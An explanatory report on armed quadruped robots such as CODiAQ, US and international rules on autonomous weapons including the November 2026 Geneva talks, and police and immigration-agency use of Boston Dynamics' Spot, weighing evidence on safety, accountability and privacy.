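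Most ground robots in the war in Ukraine run on wheels or tracks, which are cheaper than legs and don't need power to stay upright. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many US ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. Operators still control Ukraine's ground robots during missions, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна.

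### The first armed quadrupeds

In October 2021, the US company SWORD International exhibited a Vision 60 with a remotely fired rifle on its back at a trade show. The maker said the rifle could hit targets 1,200 metres away, but the display was not evidence of that range.

In September 2023, US Marines in California fired a rocket launcher from a small quadruped robot, which the specialist press identified from official photographs as a Unitree Go1. In 2024, US Army photographs from a test site in Saudi Arabia showed a Vision 60 carrying a rifle in a turret. The Marines' special operations command confirmed the same year that it was evaluating armed quadrupeds. The maker of the weapon system said its software finds and tracks people, vehicles and drones, then leaves the decision to fire to a remote operator.

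These records show that a quadruped can carry and fire a weapon. They do not include hit rates, accidental shots or mistaken targets.

### CODiAQ

The best-documented armed quadruped is CODiAQ (Controller-Operated Direct Action Quadruped), which Skyborne Technologies builds on the Vision 60 (Taylor, 2026, *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations*). It carries either a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. A spokesperson for US Special Operations Command confirmed to White that the command was considering both weapons. Defence sources told White that the grenade launcher could hold up to five rounds and the shotgun up to ten.

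In May 2026, Skyborne announced that the US government had granted CODiAQ a limited safety release, which allows the robot to enter operational tests and combat evaluations. A company statement published by HeliOps describes a $6.5 million contract for 14 robots and 28 weapon modules, with training and two years of maintenance. That is about $464,000 per robot, including two weapon modules and its share of the support. An army can't treat such an expensive robot as expendable, the way Ukraine treats its cheaper ground robots.

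In the same statement, the government's programme manager, Michael Trexler, said that his team was working with Skyborne to deliver the robots and live-fire training to operators in October 2026. Neither Skyborne nor the US government appears to have announced that the training took place, so it may have been delayed or held without publicity.

### Who walks, aims, identifies and fires

Whether a person controls CODiAQ depends on which of its functions the question is about:

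| Function | What controls it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and balance | Software | Maker's statement |
| Route | The operator and software share it, but the division is unclear | Maker's statement and second-hand reporting |
| Recognising possible targets | Software assists the operator | Maker's statement |
| Aiming | Software calculates the shot, but who makes the final adjustment is unclear | Maker's statement |
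| Firing | The operator | Maker's statement |

The maker uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In its launch announcement, Skyborne Technologies (2025) says that the quadruped "operates autonomously" so that its single operator can concentrate on the mission. The announcement also describes a handheld controller and target-recognition software. 24 Канал's *От разведки до огня*, which relays other press reports, mentions autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. In context, these phrases seem to describe movement. Taylor reports that Skyborne describes the whole system as having "operator-in-the-loop control".

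The functions also affect each other, because the walking software moves the platform that holds the weapon. Suppose the operator has aimed at a doorway 100 metres away when one of the robot's feet slips on gravel. The controller correctly shifts the body to keep the robot balanced, but this turns the weapon by one degree. The shot then lands about 1.7 metres to the side, possibly in the next room. A good weapon mount can compensate for such movements or block the shot until the aim is steady. The US military is aware of the issue, since an official told White that his office was following user feedback on a project to stabilise weapons on robots.

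An armed robot needs a safe state for its weapon as well as its legs. When the radio link fails, the weapon should lock at once, but the legs may need power for longer. A single switch that cuts all power would stop the weapon from firing, but the robot would collapse with the weapon still loaded. Separate circuits for the weapon and legs avoid this, provided the weapon's lock doesn't depend on the robot's main computer.

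The security flaws reported in the Vision 60 would also matter more on an armed robot. It isn't publicly known whether CODiAQ has them or whether its weapon controls run on a separate network.

### What a safety release tests

In the US Army, test officials issue a safety release before soldiers handle a new system. This document describes the known hazards and sets limits on use. For an armed quadruped, the hazards would include the weapon firing when the robot falls, a battery fire, or the weapon staying armed after the control link fails. According to the statement in HeliOps, Army testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland checked "key system safety requirements" against the department's standards.

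This kind of release mainly protects the people who operate the robot or stand near it. It doesn't establish that the software can tell a combatant from a civilian, or that a tired operator will notice when the software is wrong. Operational tests can check both, but only if the tests include people who look like targets but aren't. A separate legal review considers whether a new weapon is lawful.

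The release is "limited", so it may apply only to certain users, sites or types of ammunition. Neither the Army nor Skyborne appears to have published the limits, the number of trials or the failures. The release is therefore good evidence that government testers examined the robot and found it safe enough to evaluate further, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe to use on a residential street.

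### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest known version dates from 25 January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

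The directive sets no fixed level of human judgment. US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment need not mean manual control of each shot. A commander may already be exercising it by deciding where, when and for how long to switch a weapon on. The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop for every shot.

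It does distinguish between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although some defensive systems are exempt and a deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Developers must test whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot stay within the time and area its commander set, it must end the engagement or request further instructions from the operator.

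Neither definition refers to walking. If CODiAQ's operator does select every target, the robot counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, however much of its movement the software controls. A software change that let it choose its own targets and fire at them would make it autonomous without changing any visible part, so an inspector couldn't tell its class from the hardware alone.

A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must also not select new targets after it loses contact with its operator. The rule is sensible because a robot without a link needs autonomy to walk and return to base, but not to select targets.

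Human selection is a weaker safeguard than the directive's definitions imply. If the software outlines a person on the screen and the operator presses a button, the operator has formally selected the target. But because of automation bias, the operator may only have accepted the software's suggestion. The directive calls for training and for displays that are easy to understand, but these requirements can't guarantee that the operator looks carefully.

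### China's armed quadrupeds

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed footage of an armed four-legged robot in a joint exercise with Cambodia. The next month, Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that US lawmakers wanted the military to examine the threat. State television shows what the Chinese authorities want people to see. The footage shows that the robot could fire a rifle in a prepared exercise, but not how it chose its targets or how often it missed.

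The fullest independent account is an August 2026 Reuters investigation, published in The Standard as *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. It describes television footage of Unitree Go2 robots alongside Chinese troops and of a modified Unitree B1 firing an assault rifle. In October 2025, Chinese media showed another company's "Robot Wolf" quadrupeds in mock beach landings. According to Reuters, the US and Chinese militaries have both explored walking robots, but neither has yet deployed them widely on battlefields.

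Reuters also traced Unitree's best-selling designs to research that the US military had paid for. Between 2010 and 2020, a US Army programme funded work on quadrupeds at universities and companies. In 2016, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the robot's legs. With little gearing in the way, the motors respond to forces on the feet, so the controller can detect the ground more easily. A robot's ability to adapt and recover from a missing stair depends partly on this.

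The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built on this work in its 2019 Mini Cheetah robot. Ben Katz, who helped develop the robot, had described its motor units in a thesis a few months earlier, and within six months he found Chinese copies for sale online. He told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had cited the American research in his own 2016 thesis.

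According to Reuters, none of this was underhanded, because the US researchers had published their findings openly. Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, said the company copied the Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design but did its own engineering for mass production. Some of the sources have an interest in the story. Gavin Kenneally, for example, took part in the Pennsylvania research and later founded Ghost Robotics, which competes with Unitree.

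The American Vision 60 and Unitree's robots therefore share some design ancestry. Export and import restrictions can't withdraw designs that are already public, but they can affect who buys the finished robots. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, and in July, the US communications regulator banned imports of future foreign-made quadrupeds and humanoids. These measures depend on where a robot comes from, so they don't affect a US-made quadruped with a grenade launcher.

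### What the 2022 pledge has prevented

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others do so, to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so the letter did not rule out unarmed military work such as patrol and bomb disposal.

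Ghost Robotics did not sign. In 2021, its then chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company didn't make weapons and sold only to the United States and allied governments, but would not dictate how those customers used the robots. The argument for this position is that elected governments answer to voters and courts, while a company's directors do not. The position also serves the commercial interests of a company whose main customers are armies. It depends on governments having adequate rules, which they have failed to agree on internationally.

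The pledge did not keep signatories' designs out of armed tests. Unitree signed it, yet Chinese state television later showed a Unitree B1 with a rifle. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and the footage doesn't show who fitted the weapon or whether the company helped. The rocket launcher that the US Marines tested was also mounted on what appeared to be a Unitree robot. Unitree sold 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 and can't track each one after the sale, particularly when its Go2 costs as little as $1,600.

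The pledge may have discouraged companies from developing weapon mounts or giving technical support to people who wanted them, but nobody can count projects that never started. Boston Dynamics already prohibited armed use of Spot in its sales terms before 2022, so the apparent absence of armed Spots isn't clear evidence that the pledge had an effect. In the United States, weapons were instead mounted on robots made by a company that had not signed.

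A technical barrier would be more convincing than a promise. A maker could, for example, refuse software support for a robot with unauthorised equipment, or withhold access to the joint controls that a recoiling weapon might require. A determined army could still replace the software, as researchers have done on Spot, but this would take more effort than mounting a rifle.

### Would armed robots make fighting less deadly?

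The basic argument for armed quadrupeds is that a robot can enter a dangerous building instead of a soldier. In the Taipei Times article *US Army looks for robots, sparks industry battle* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre looked forward to soldiers being able to send ground robots ahead to scout and "let the robot get shot". Scharre was talking about small scouting and bomb-disposal robots, but the same reasoning applies to armed ones.

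Supporters add that a robot gives its operator time to decide whether to shoot. A soldier who meets an armed stranger in a dark room may have only a second. An operator can wait, because the worst immediate result is a damaged robot. The operator can ask a colleague, look at the person's hands, or use a loudspeaker to order them to surrender. Self-defence also becomes a weaker excuse for shooting when nobody on the operator's side is in the room.

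Critics can reply that armies may not use the extra time to make sure of a target before firing. Skyborne advertises CODiAQ as capable of "rapidly engaging multiple targets". The operator also sees the room through a camera, perhaps after a delay, and could mistake a phone for a pistol when a person in the room would not. The benefit of the extra time therefore depends on the operator's orders and the quality of the link. The advantage seems real where a commander tells operators to hold fire until they are sure, and it does not require the robot to choose targets autonomously.

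Another objection is that a government will fight more readily when it risks fewer of its own soldiers. Supporters answer that body armour and long-range missiles reduce the same risk, and that no one concludes soldiers should be less well protected. They can also point out that a commander without a robot might shell a building and kill everyone inside. But a commander without a robot might also wait, negotiate or leave the building alone, and in those cases using a robot leads to violence that would not otherwise have happened. There are far too few quadrupeds to have influenced a government's decision to go to war, so the stronger concern for now is their effect on commanders' decisions about whether to use force.

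When civilians greatly outnumber fighters, even accurate software can mark many civilians as targets. Suppose a robot searches a building containing 2 fighters and 38 civilians, and its software flags 95% of fighters but also 5% of civilians, both hypothetical rates. On average it flags 1.9 fighters and 1.9 civilians, so half of the people it marks as targets are civilians, even though it classifies 95% of people correctly. An operator who rejects nine out of ten false alarms leaves about 0.2 civilians per search marked as targets, while one who rejects only half leaves nearly one.

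Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that such systems can't understand context as people do, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard, or someone trying to surrender. The US government replies that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly. In 2023, it also argued that a treaty could hold back life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023).

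Both claims can be true because they concern different functions. Software that calculates a grenade's path more accurately can prevent harm to people next door. It doesn't help decide whether the person in the doorway is a lawful target, which is the only decision the calculation above covers. An army could get the benefit without the added risk by automating the aiming and leaving identification to people.

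### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose a grenade fired from an armed quadruped robot kills a family. The operator pressed the button, but the software had marked the room as hostile, and a late correction by the walking policy had shifted the aim. The commander had chosen to use a robot on a crowded street, and the manufacturer had updated the software a week earlier. The operator, commander and manufacturer can each blame another for the deaths.

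The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that fully autonomous weapons could leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that the programmer can't foresee each of the weapon's choices, the commander doesn't make them, and punishing a machine is meaningless. The usual reply is that a commander is responsible for sending out a weapon without understanding its limits. The state also remains answerable for what its forces do, whether or not a court can convict an individual.

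The reply works fairly well for a robot like CODiAQ, if a person chooses each target. It works less well when the commander had good test results and nobody had foreseen the failure, since criminal law usually requires some knowledge or recklessness. In either case, investigators need a record of what the operator saw, what the software recommended, how long the operator had to decide, and how the robot moved before the shot. Without that record, they may be unable to establish what happened, even if the army has assigned responsibility on paper.

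### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

In September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement. According to ThePrint, an earlier draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft or a stronger version. РБК-Україна reports that the US and Russian delegations instead secured the removal of a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

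日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises the elements that remained. States should operate these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The elements state that responsibility can't pass to a machine, but they don't settle which person bears it.

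The review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what to do with these elements. The main proposals and the result differed as follows:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
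| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during treaty negotiations instead of repeating the earlier discussions.

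Russia obstructed the conference from the first day. It blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the conference president also told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

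The talks ended before dawn on 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This is a small step beyond their previous task, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). According to Anews, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Formally, it is, but the states that prevented a commitment to one in November can do so again in 2028.

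Support for negotiations was much broader than the result suggests. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee had called for them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China abstained, though at the conference it reportedly supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the Guardian, lists them among the opponents of a new binding law.

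The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and warns that users probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit.

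A ban on unpredictable weapons would not automatically cover adaptive robots. An operator can't predict where a quadruped will put each foot, but the ICRC is concerned with who gets hurt. A robot that walks unpredictably but fires only at a target its operator has identified could comply with such a ban, provided that walking doesn't spoil its aim. The experts' September definition also excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time. An agreement based on that definition would therefore not cover CODiAQ as Skyborne describes it, but would cover a version that chose its own targets. Inspectors would again have to examine the software to tell the two versions apart.

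States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the Convention, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Løvold recommends looking beyond the Convention after the November result. A separate treaty could move faster because no opponent could block it, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States, which has the best-documented armed quadruped programme, would be unlikely to join. The experts' next meeting within the Convention begins on 1 March 2027.

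## Legged robots in policing and surveillance

The Geneva talks concern armed conflict, so an agreement there would not bind police forces. Police also send quadrupeds into people's homes, which plant operators have no reason to do. The robots are almost always unarmed, and officers usually use them to see inside a place before anyone goes in.

### What the officer steers

Most of the public record concerns Spot, which weighs about 34 kg. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, describes an officer guiding it with a tablet that resembles a video-game controller while watching live video, which colleagues can follow on larger screens nearby. The work divides roughly like this:

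| Task | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Look into a building | Steers from room to room and points the cameras | Places the feet, climbs stairs, avoids obstacles |
| Open a door | Chooses the door and marks the handle on the screen | Moves the arm, turns the handle, braces the legs |
| Talk to a barricaded person | Speaks and listens through the robot | Keeps the robot standing |
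| Inspect a package | Positions the camera or gripper and judges what the object is | Shifts the body to balance the arm |

People have more control over quadrupeds in policing than in most other settings. One officer watches one robot, usually from a short distance, and makes every decision that doesn't have to be instant. The software still controls some details that affect people nearby. For example, an operator chooses to open a door, but the software moves the arm and may not be able to distinguish a stuck door from one with somebody lying behind it.

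### How many forces have one

In November 2025, Boston Dynamics told Kelly that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units that handle armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada were using its Spot robot. Nobody appears to have checked this count independently. The United States has 466 bomb squads, according to a Boston Dynamics customer story. Sixty squads would be about 13% of that total, but the actual share using Spot is lower because the 60 include SWAT teams and Canadian forces.

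The Criminal Justice Testing and Evaluation Consortium's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* described police use as "not currently widespread", so the phrase "becoming standard" in the title of Kelly's article is too strong. Spot's maker says that police interest has surged over two years, but that most of the roughly 2,000 Spots in operation belong to other customers, mainly industrial ones.

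Legged robots have spread slowly partly because of their price. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons. Robin Murphy, a rescue-robot researcher, told Kelly that a department has to decide whether the extra mobility of legs justifies their cost and complexity.

### Dallas and San Francisco

Critics of police robots most often cite a 2016 case in Dallas that involved a robot with no legs and no autonomy. In July of that year, after a gunman killed five police officers and barricaded himself, police attached an explosive to a remotely controlled robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. SecurityInformed describes this as the first killing of a suspect by robot.

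The Dallas case shows that police can turn an unarmed robot into a weapon within hours, without the maker's help. Sean Bielat, whose company Endeavor Robotics had sold a few hundred robots to police, called using the robot with an explosive "off label" and did not know whether his company had made it. People made every decision, so the case does not show that software will choose whom to kill. It also can't show whether the killing was necessary, which depends on what else the police could have done. A four-legged robot would mainly change where police could repeat the tactic, for instance at the top of a staircase.

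San Francisco tried to decide in advance when police could use a robot to kill. A California law, AB 481, requires elected bodies to approve the rules for certain police equipment, including ground robots. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that allowed police to use robots for lethal force when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to mount guns on robots but might equip them with explosives, as Dallas police had.

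On 6 December, after a week of protest, the board reversed its decision. It temporarily barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. The episode is a good argument for making such rules in public, since people objected before anyone had used the power. But a later board could lift the ban just as quickly.

### New York's withdrawal and return

New York's police department began using a Spot robot in 2020 and gave it up in April 2021, shortly after officers took it to a public housing building in Manhattan. According to Kelly, critics objected to the expense during a budget squeeze and to the robot's role in surveillance. In April 2023, the city announced that the robot would return, and the department later bought two.

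Some people objected to the neighbourhoods where police used the robots. When Los Angeles debated its own Spot in 2023, an objector quoted by LAist complained that some of the first uses elsewhere had been in public housing. Better walking software would not have answered the objections, because they were not about falls or injuries. New York's reversals also provide little evidence of how well the robot worked, because neither seems to have been based on a published record of its performance.

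### A standoff in Hyannis

In March 2024, a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, held his mother at knifepoint and fired at police from inside a house. Boston 25 News' *Spot, a robotic K9 shot during a police standoff in Hyannis* reports that the standoff lasted seven hours and that state police sent in a Spot robot to find him. He shot the robot three times, in the gripper, an elbow and the body, and partly disabled it. Police then used tear gas and arrested him. According to Boston Dynamics, nobody had shot a Spot during a police operation before.

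John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot, said it took bullets that could have been meant for somebody else (WSVN's *‘Spot,’ the robotic police dog, helps MDPD during hours-long standoff*). He may be right, but without Spot, the police might not have sent an officer. They might have waited longer, used gas earlier or sent a tracked robot. The man might also have fired less if nothing had come towards him.

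The standoff also raises a practical problem, because a legged robot uses power to stay balanced. Ragosa puts Spot's battery life at about an hour and a half, so a robot on watch for seven hours would need at least four battery changes. It can save power by lying down, but then it has a lower view and takes longer to move away.

Other accounts have the same limits. In St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, a SWAT team used Spot to look inside a crashed car where a man was holding his three-year-old son. Police in Miami-Dade used a Spot robot to clear a path to a vehicle before arresting an armed man. Both operations ended well, but police forces and Spot's manufacturer choose which operations to publicise, and a list of successes can't show how often the robot was useless or made things worse.

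### What Los Angeles wrote down

Logging every use avoids that selection. In May 2023, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8–4 to accept a donated Spot worth $277,917. According to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023), the council required quarterly reports on each deployment, its outcome and any problems.

Audacy's *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?* reports that police used the robot four times in roughly the first year. In August 2023, it removed two weapons lying near a wounded suspect at a strip mall in Koreatown. NBC Los Angeles reports that between October and December, officers used it to watch a man suspected of firing into a neighbour's flat, and tried to use it to contain a gun while they negotiated with a man on a bus. The fourth use was in Van Nuys in late January 2024.

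The next four appear in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Inspection for 2024* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025:

| Date | Situation | What the robot did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Search for further suspects after a police shooting | Opened a door and checked the yard and several rooms | Its gripper camera failed, and a police dog team finished the search. Nobody was inside |
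| 21 December 2024 | Man wanted for an assault with a sword | Searched a neighbour's flat with a thermal camera | He came out during the search, and police arrested him |
| 11 February 2025 | Armed man possibly in a shed | Searched around the shed and let the operator watch him come out with a pistol | He fled, and police arrested him later |
| 27 March 2025 | Building where a man with a rifle had been, after his arrest | Checked the route through the building | Officers completed their search |

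The log supports the case for legged robots fairly well. In three of the four incidents, officers chose the quadruped because they expected vegetation, clutter or debris to stop a tracked robot. The Koreatown incident is the closest to a direct comparison, because an older wheeled robot had already failed at the task there, as Hayes (2023) reports in *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using*.

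The Koreatown incident also shows how police work can make it hard to keep the two-metre safety distance in Spot's user guide. A robot picking up weapons beside a wounded man probably has to come closer than that, and he may be unable to move away.

One equipment failure in four uses is too little data to estimate a failure rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. The log records no falls, but it omits the hours of operation and whether the robot lost its radio link, so a careful buyer can't use it to calculate a failure rate per hour.

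In the February incident, the operator did not record the robot's video, but his body camera captured what happened, and the department stored that footage as evidence. The police report still concludes that all four uses followed "all established protocols and procedures". SWAT, which operates the robot, evaluated these uses itself, and an outside reviewer might have been less favorable.

The log has no figure for complaints, though there may have been some. AB 481 requires a separate annual report on police equipment that includes a summary of complaints, so a reader has to consult both documents. In September 2024, the council also reduced the number of reports it requires from four a year to two.

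### The missing comparison

These cases are not enough to conclude that quadrupeds reduce injuries, because the public logs contain only incidents in which police used a robot. They would have to be compared with similar incidents that police handled without one.

A simple comparison of averages could also mislead. A team needs time to fetch a quadruped and get permission to use it, so it may use one mostly when a suspect is already contained. Such incidents might end peacefully anyway, which would make the robot look better than it is. If teams save the robot for the most dangerous cases, the comparison would make it look worse than it is.

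Researchers would need data on many incidents to tell whether robots reduce injuries at barricades. If one barricade in 20 ended with an injury when police had no robot, and a robot halved that risk, they would need about 900 incidents with a robot and 900 comparable ones without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four uses a year, Los Angeles would take 225 years to record 900 incidents with a robot. If 60 teams used their robots as often and published the same details, they would take less than four years.

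Police forces already hold much of the data needed on incidents without a robot. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, for example, has reviewed SWAT call-outs, including barricades, and researchers could use records of that kind. They would have to match these incidents with ones involving a robot by weapon, building and the presence of hostages. They would also need to count injuries to suspects and bystanders, shots fired and use of tear gas, since a robot could protect officers while leading them to force an ending sooner.

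### From standoffs to patrols

A robot's ability to walk by itself matters more in surveillance than in a standoff, because surveillance is open-ended. Having an officer steer a quadruped around a district all day would cost too much, but a robot that repeats a route alone needs attention only when something goes wrong. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that Spot can learn to run such missions without an operator, while few drones can do so reliably indoors.

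In May 2020, during the pandemic, Singapore's parks agency tested a Spot robot in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park for two weeks. The robot walked through the park playing a recorded request to keep a metre apart, and CNN International reported that its cameras estimated the number of visitors. Staff controlled the robot remotely, and an officer accompanied it. The authorities said that the cameras could not recognise individuals and collected no personal data.

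The assurance covered only that trial's software and settings. A robot that counts visitors can be fitted with a system that identifies them, and a passer-by can't see the difference. Boston Dynamics gave a similar assurance about four robot dogs that guarded a stadium and a broadcast centre during the 2026 World Cup in the United States, saying they had no facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*.

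A robot can also stay in use after the purpose that justified buying it has ended. Honolulu's police spent $150,000 of federal pandemic relief on a Spot, mainly to take the temperatures of homeless people at a tent shelter. An officer there suggested that it could later help with chemical spills or disasters, if the chief "saw fit" (Ladao, in *Honolulu PD showcases robot dog, says it will benefit community for years*). Those uses are reasonable, but this arrangement leaves the decision to one official. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Government Technology that he would much prefer health departments to control robots bought for health work.

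### The immigration-enforcement purchase

The most disputed purchase so far is by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants. In August 2026, *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) reported that the agency wanted Spots to improve "officer safety". ICE expected to spend $1–2 million without inviting competing bids, according to *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026).

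The planning document described remote inspection and hazard assessment in places that might endanger staff. On 25 September, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, awarded Radeco a contract for about $1.3 million. Radeco is a Connecticut company that sells a modified Spot called Cerberus (Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal*). The contract covers four robots at about $325,000 each, including accessories.

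Contract records emphasise tunnels under the Mexican border, and the robots will carry radiation and gas sensors. But Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* quotes a description of a five-foot arm that can see "on top of closets, bunk beds, and some crawl spaces". Closets and bunk beds suggest that ICE expects to search places where people live or sleep, which could include smugglers' safe houses or family flats. TecnoAndroid's *Boston Dynamics, Spot all’ICE nonostante la petizione interna* adds that the purchase documents mention listening for movement inside buildings.

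ICE says that its criminal investigators will be the main users, not the branch that carries out deportations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot*. Boston Dynamics went further and called any suggestion that the robots would support detentions or deportations "false", but the company can't know that, because ICE's public statements don't rule it out. The word "main" doesn't exclude other users, and ICE's spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency constantly assesses what its officers need to "arrest and remove" people, though the spokesperson was talking about equipment in general, not describing a plan for Spot.

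Privacy groups object to the robots' cameras and to the places the robots might go. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, fears they will appear at protests. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants ICE to explain how the machines will work without violating people's rights. Other questions are how long ICE will store the recordings and whether it will add facial recognition.

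In reply, ICE says the robot is an additional tool for assessing danger before officers or the public are put at risk, and "does not replace law enforcement officers or their judgment". An official also said the robots would not make arrests, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*. These are sensible answers about safety and control, but they don't address the privacy objection, because an officer can be in full control of a robot that films the inside of a home without good reason. ICE had also not said where it would use the robots or how it would train the operators.

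It is also unclear how much the operators will do. The plan describes remote operation, but documents about Cerberus describe repeated autonomous missions with minimal operator intervention, according to UA.News' *More than 300 Boston Dynamics employees oppose ICE deal*. These missions could be tunnel inspections on a fixed route or street patrols, which pose very different privacy risks.

At Boston Dynamics, which employs about 1,400 people, about 300 people signed an internal petition against the sale. Nearly half signed anonymously, so the company says it can't confirm that all the signers are employees. Its interim chief executive, Amanda McMaster, replied that the decision was final and that the terms of sale prohibit using the robots to harm or intimidate people.

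### Can a maker stop misuse?

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued to FedScoop against relying on those terms in the maker's contract, which would not protect anyone during an operation. If ICE agents used the robots to herd fleeing migrants, he said, the only practical checks at that moment would be the person holding the controller and the way the government had set up the network. Lawsuits and public pressure would come later.

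The contract contains a stronger remedy than he implies. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in a version dated December 2025, bans intentionally using the robot to harm or intimidate any person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. Such use immediately ends the software licence and can void the warranty, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality".

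To use that power during an incident, the company would have to learn of the misuse, judge it correctly and reach the robot over a network that the customer controls. Eddington is therefore right about the most important period, the incident itself. A quick remote shutdown might also be undesirable, since a balancing robot could fall on somebody, and attackers could target any channel that lets a maker disable a police robot.

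Terms can do more before a sale and after an incident. A maker can refuse a sale, or it can withhold repairs and software updates, which gradually makes a fleet less useful. This gives customers who want to keep their robots some reason to follow the terms, but only if they believe the maker would act. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics did not answer when a reporter asked what happens to customers who break the terms. The company says it has found no violations, but this is weak reassurance unless it has a way to detect them.

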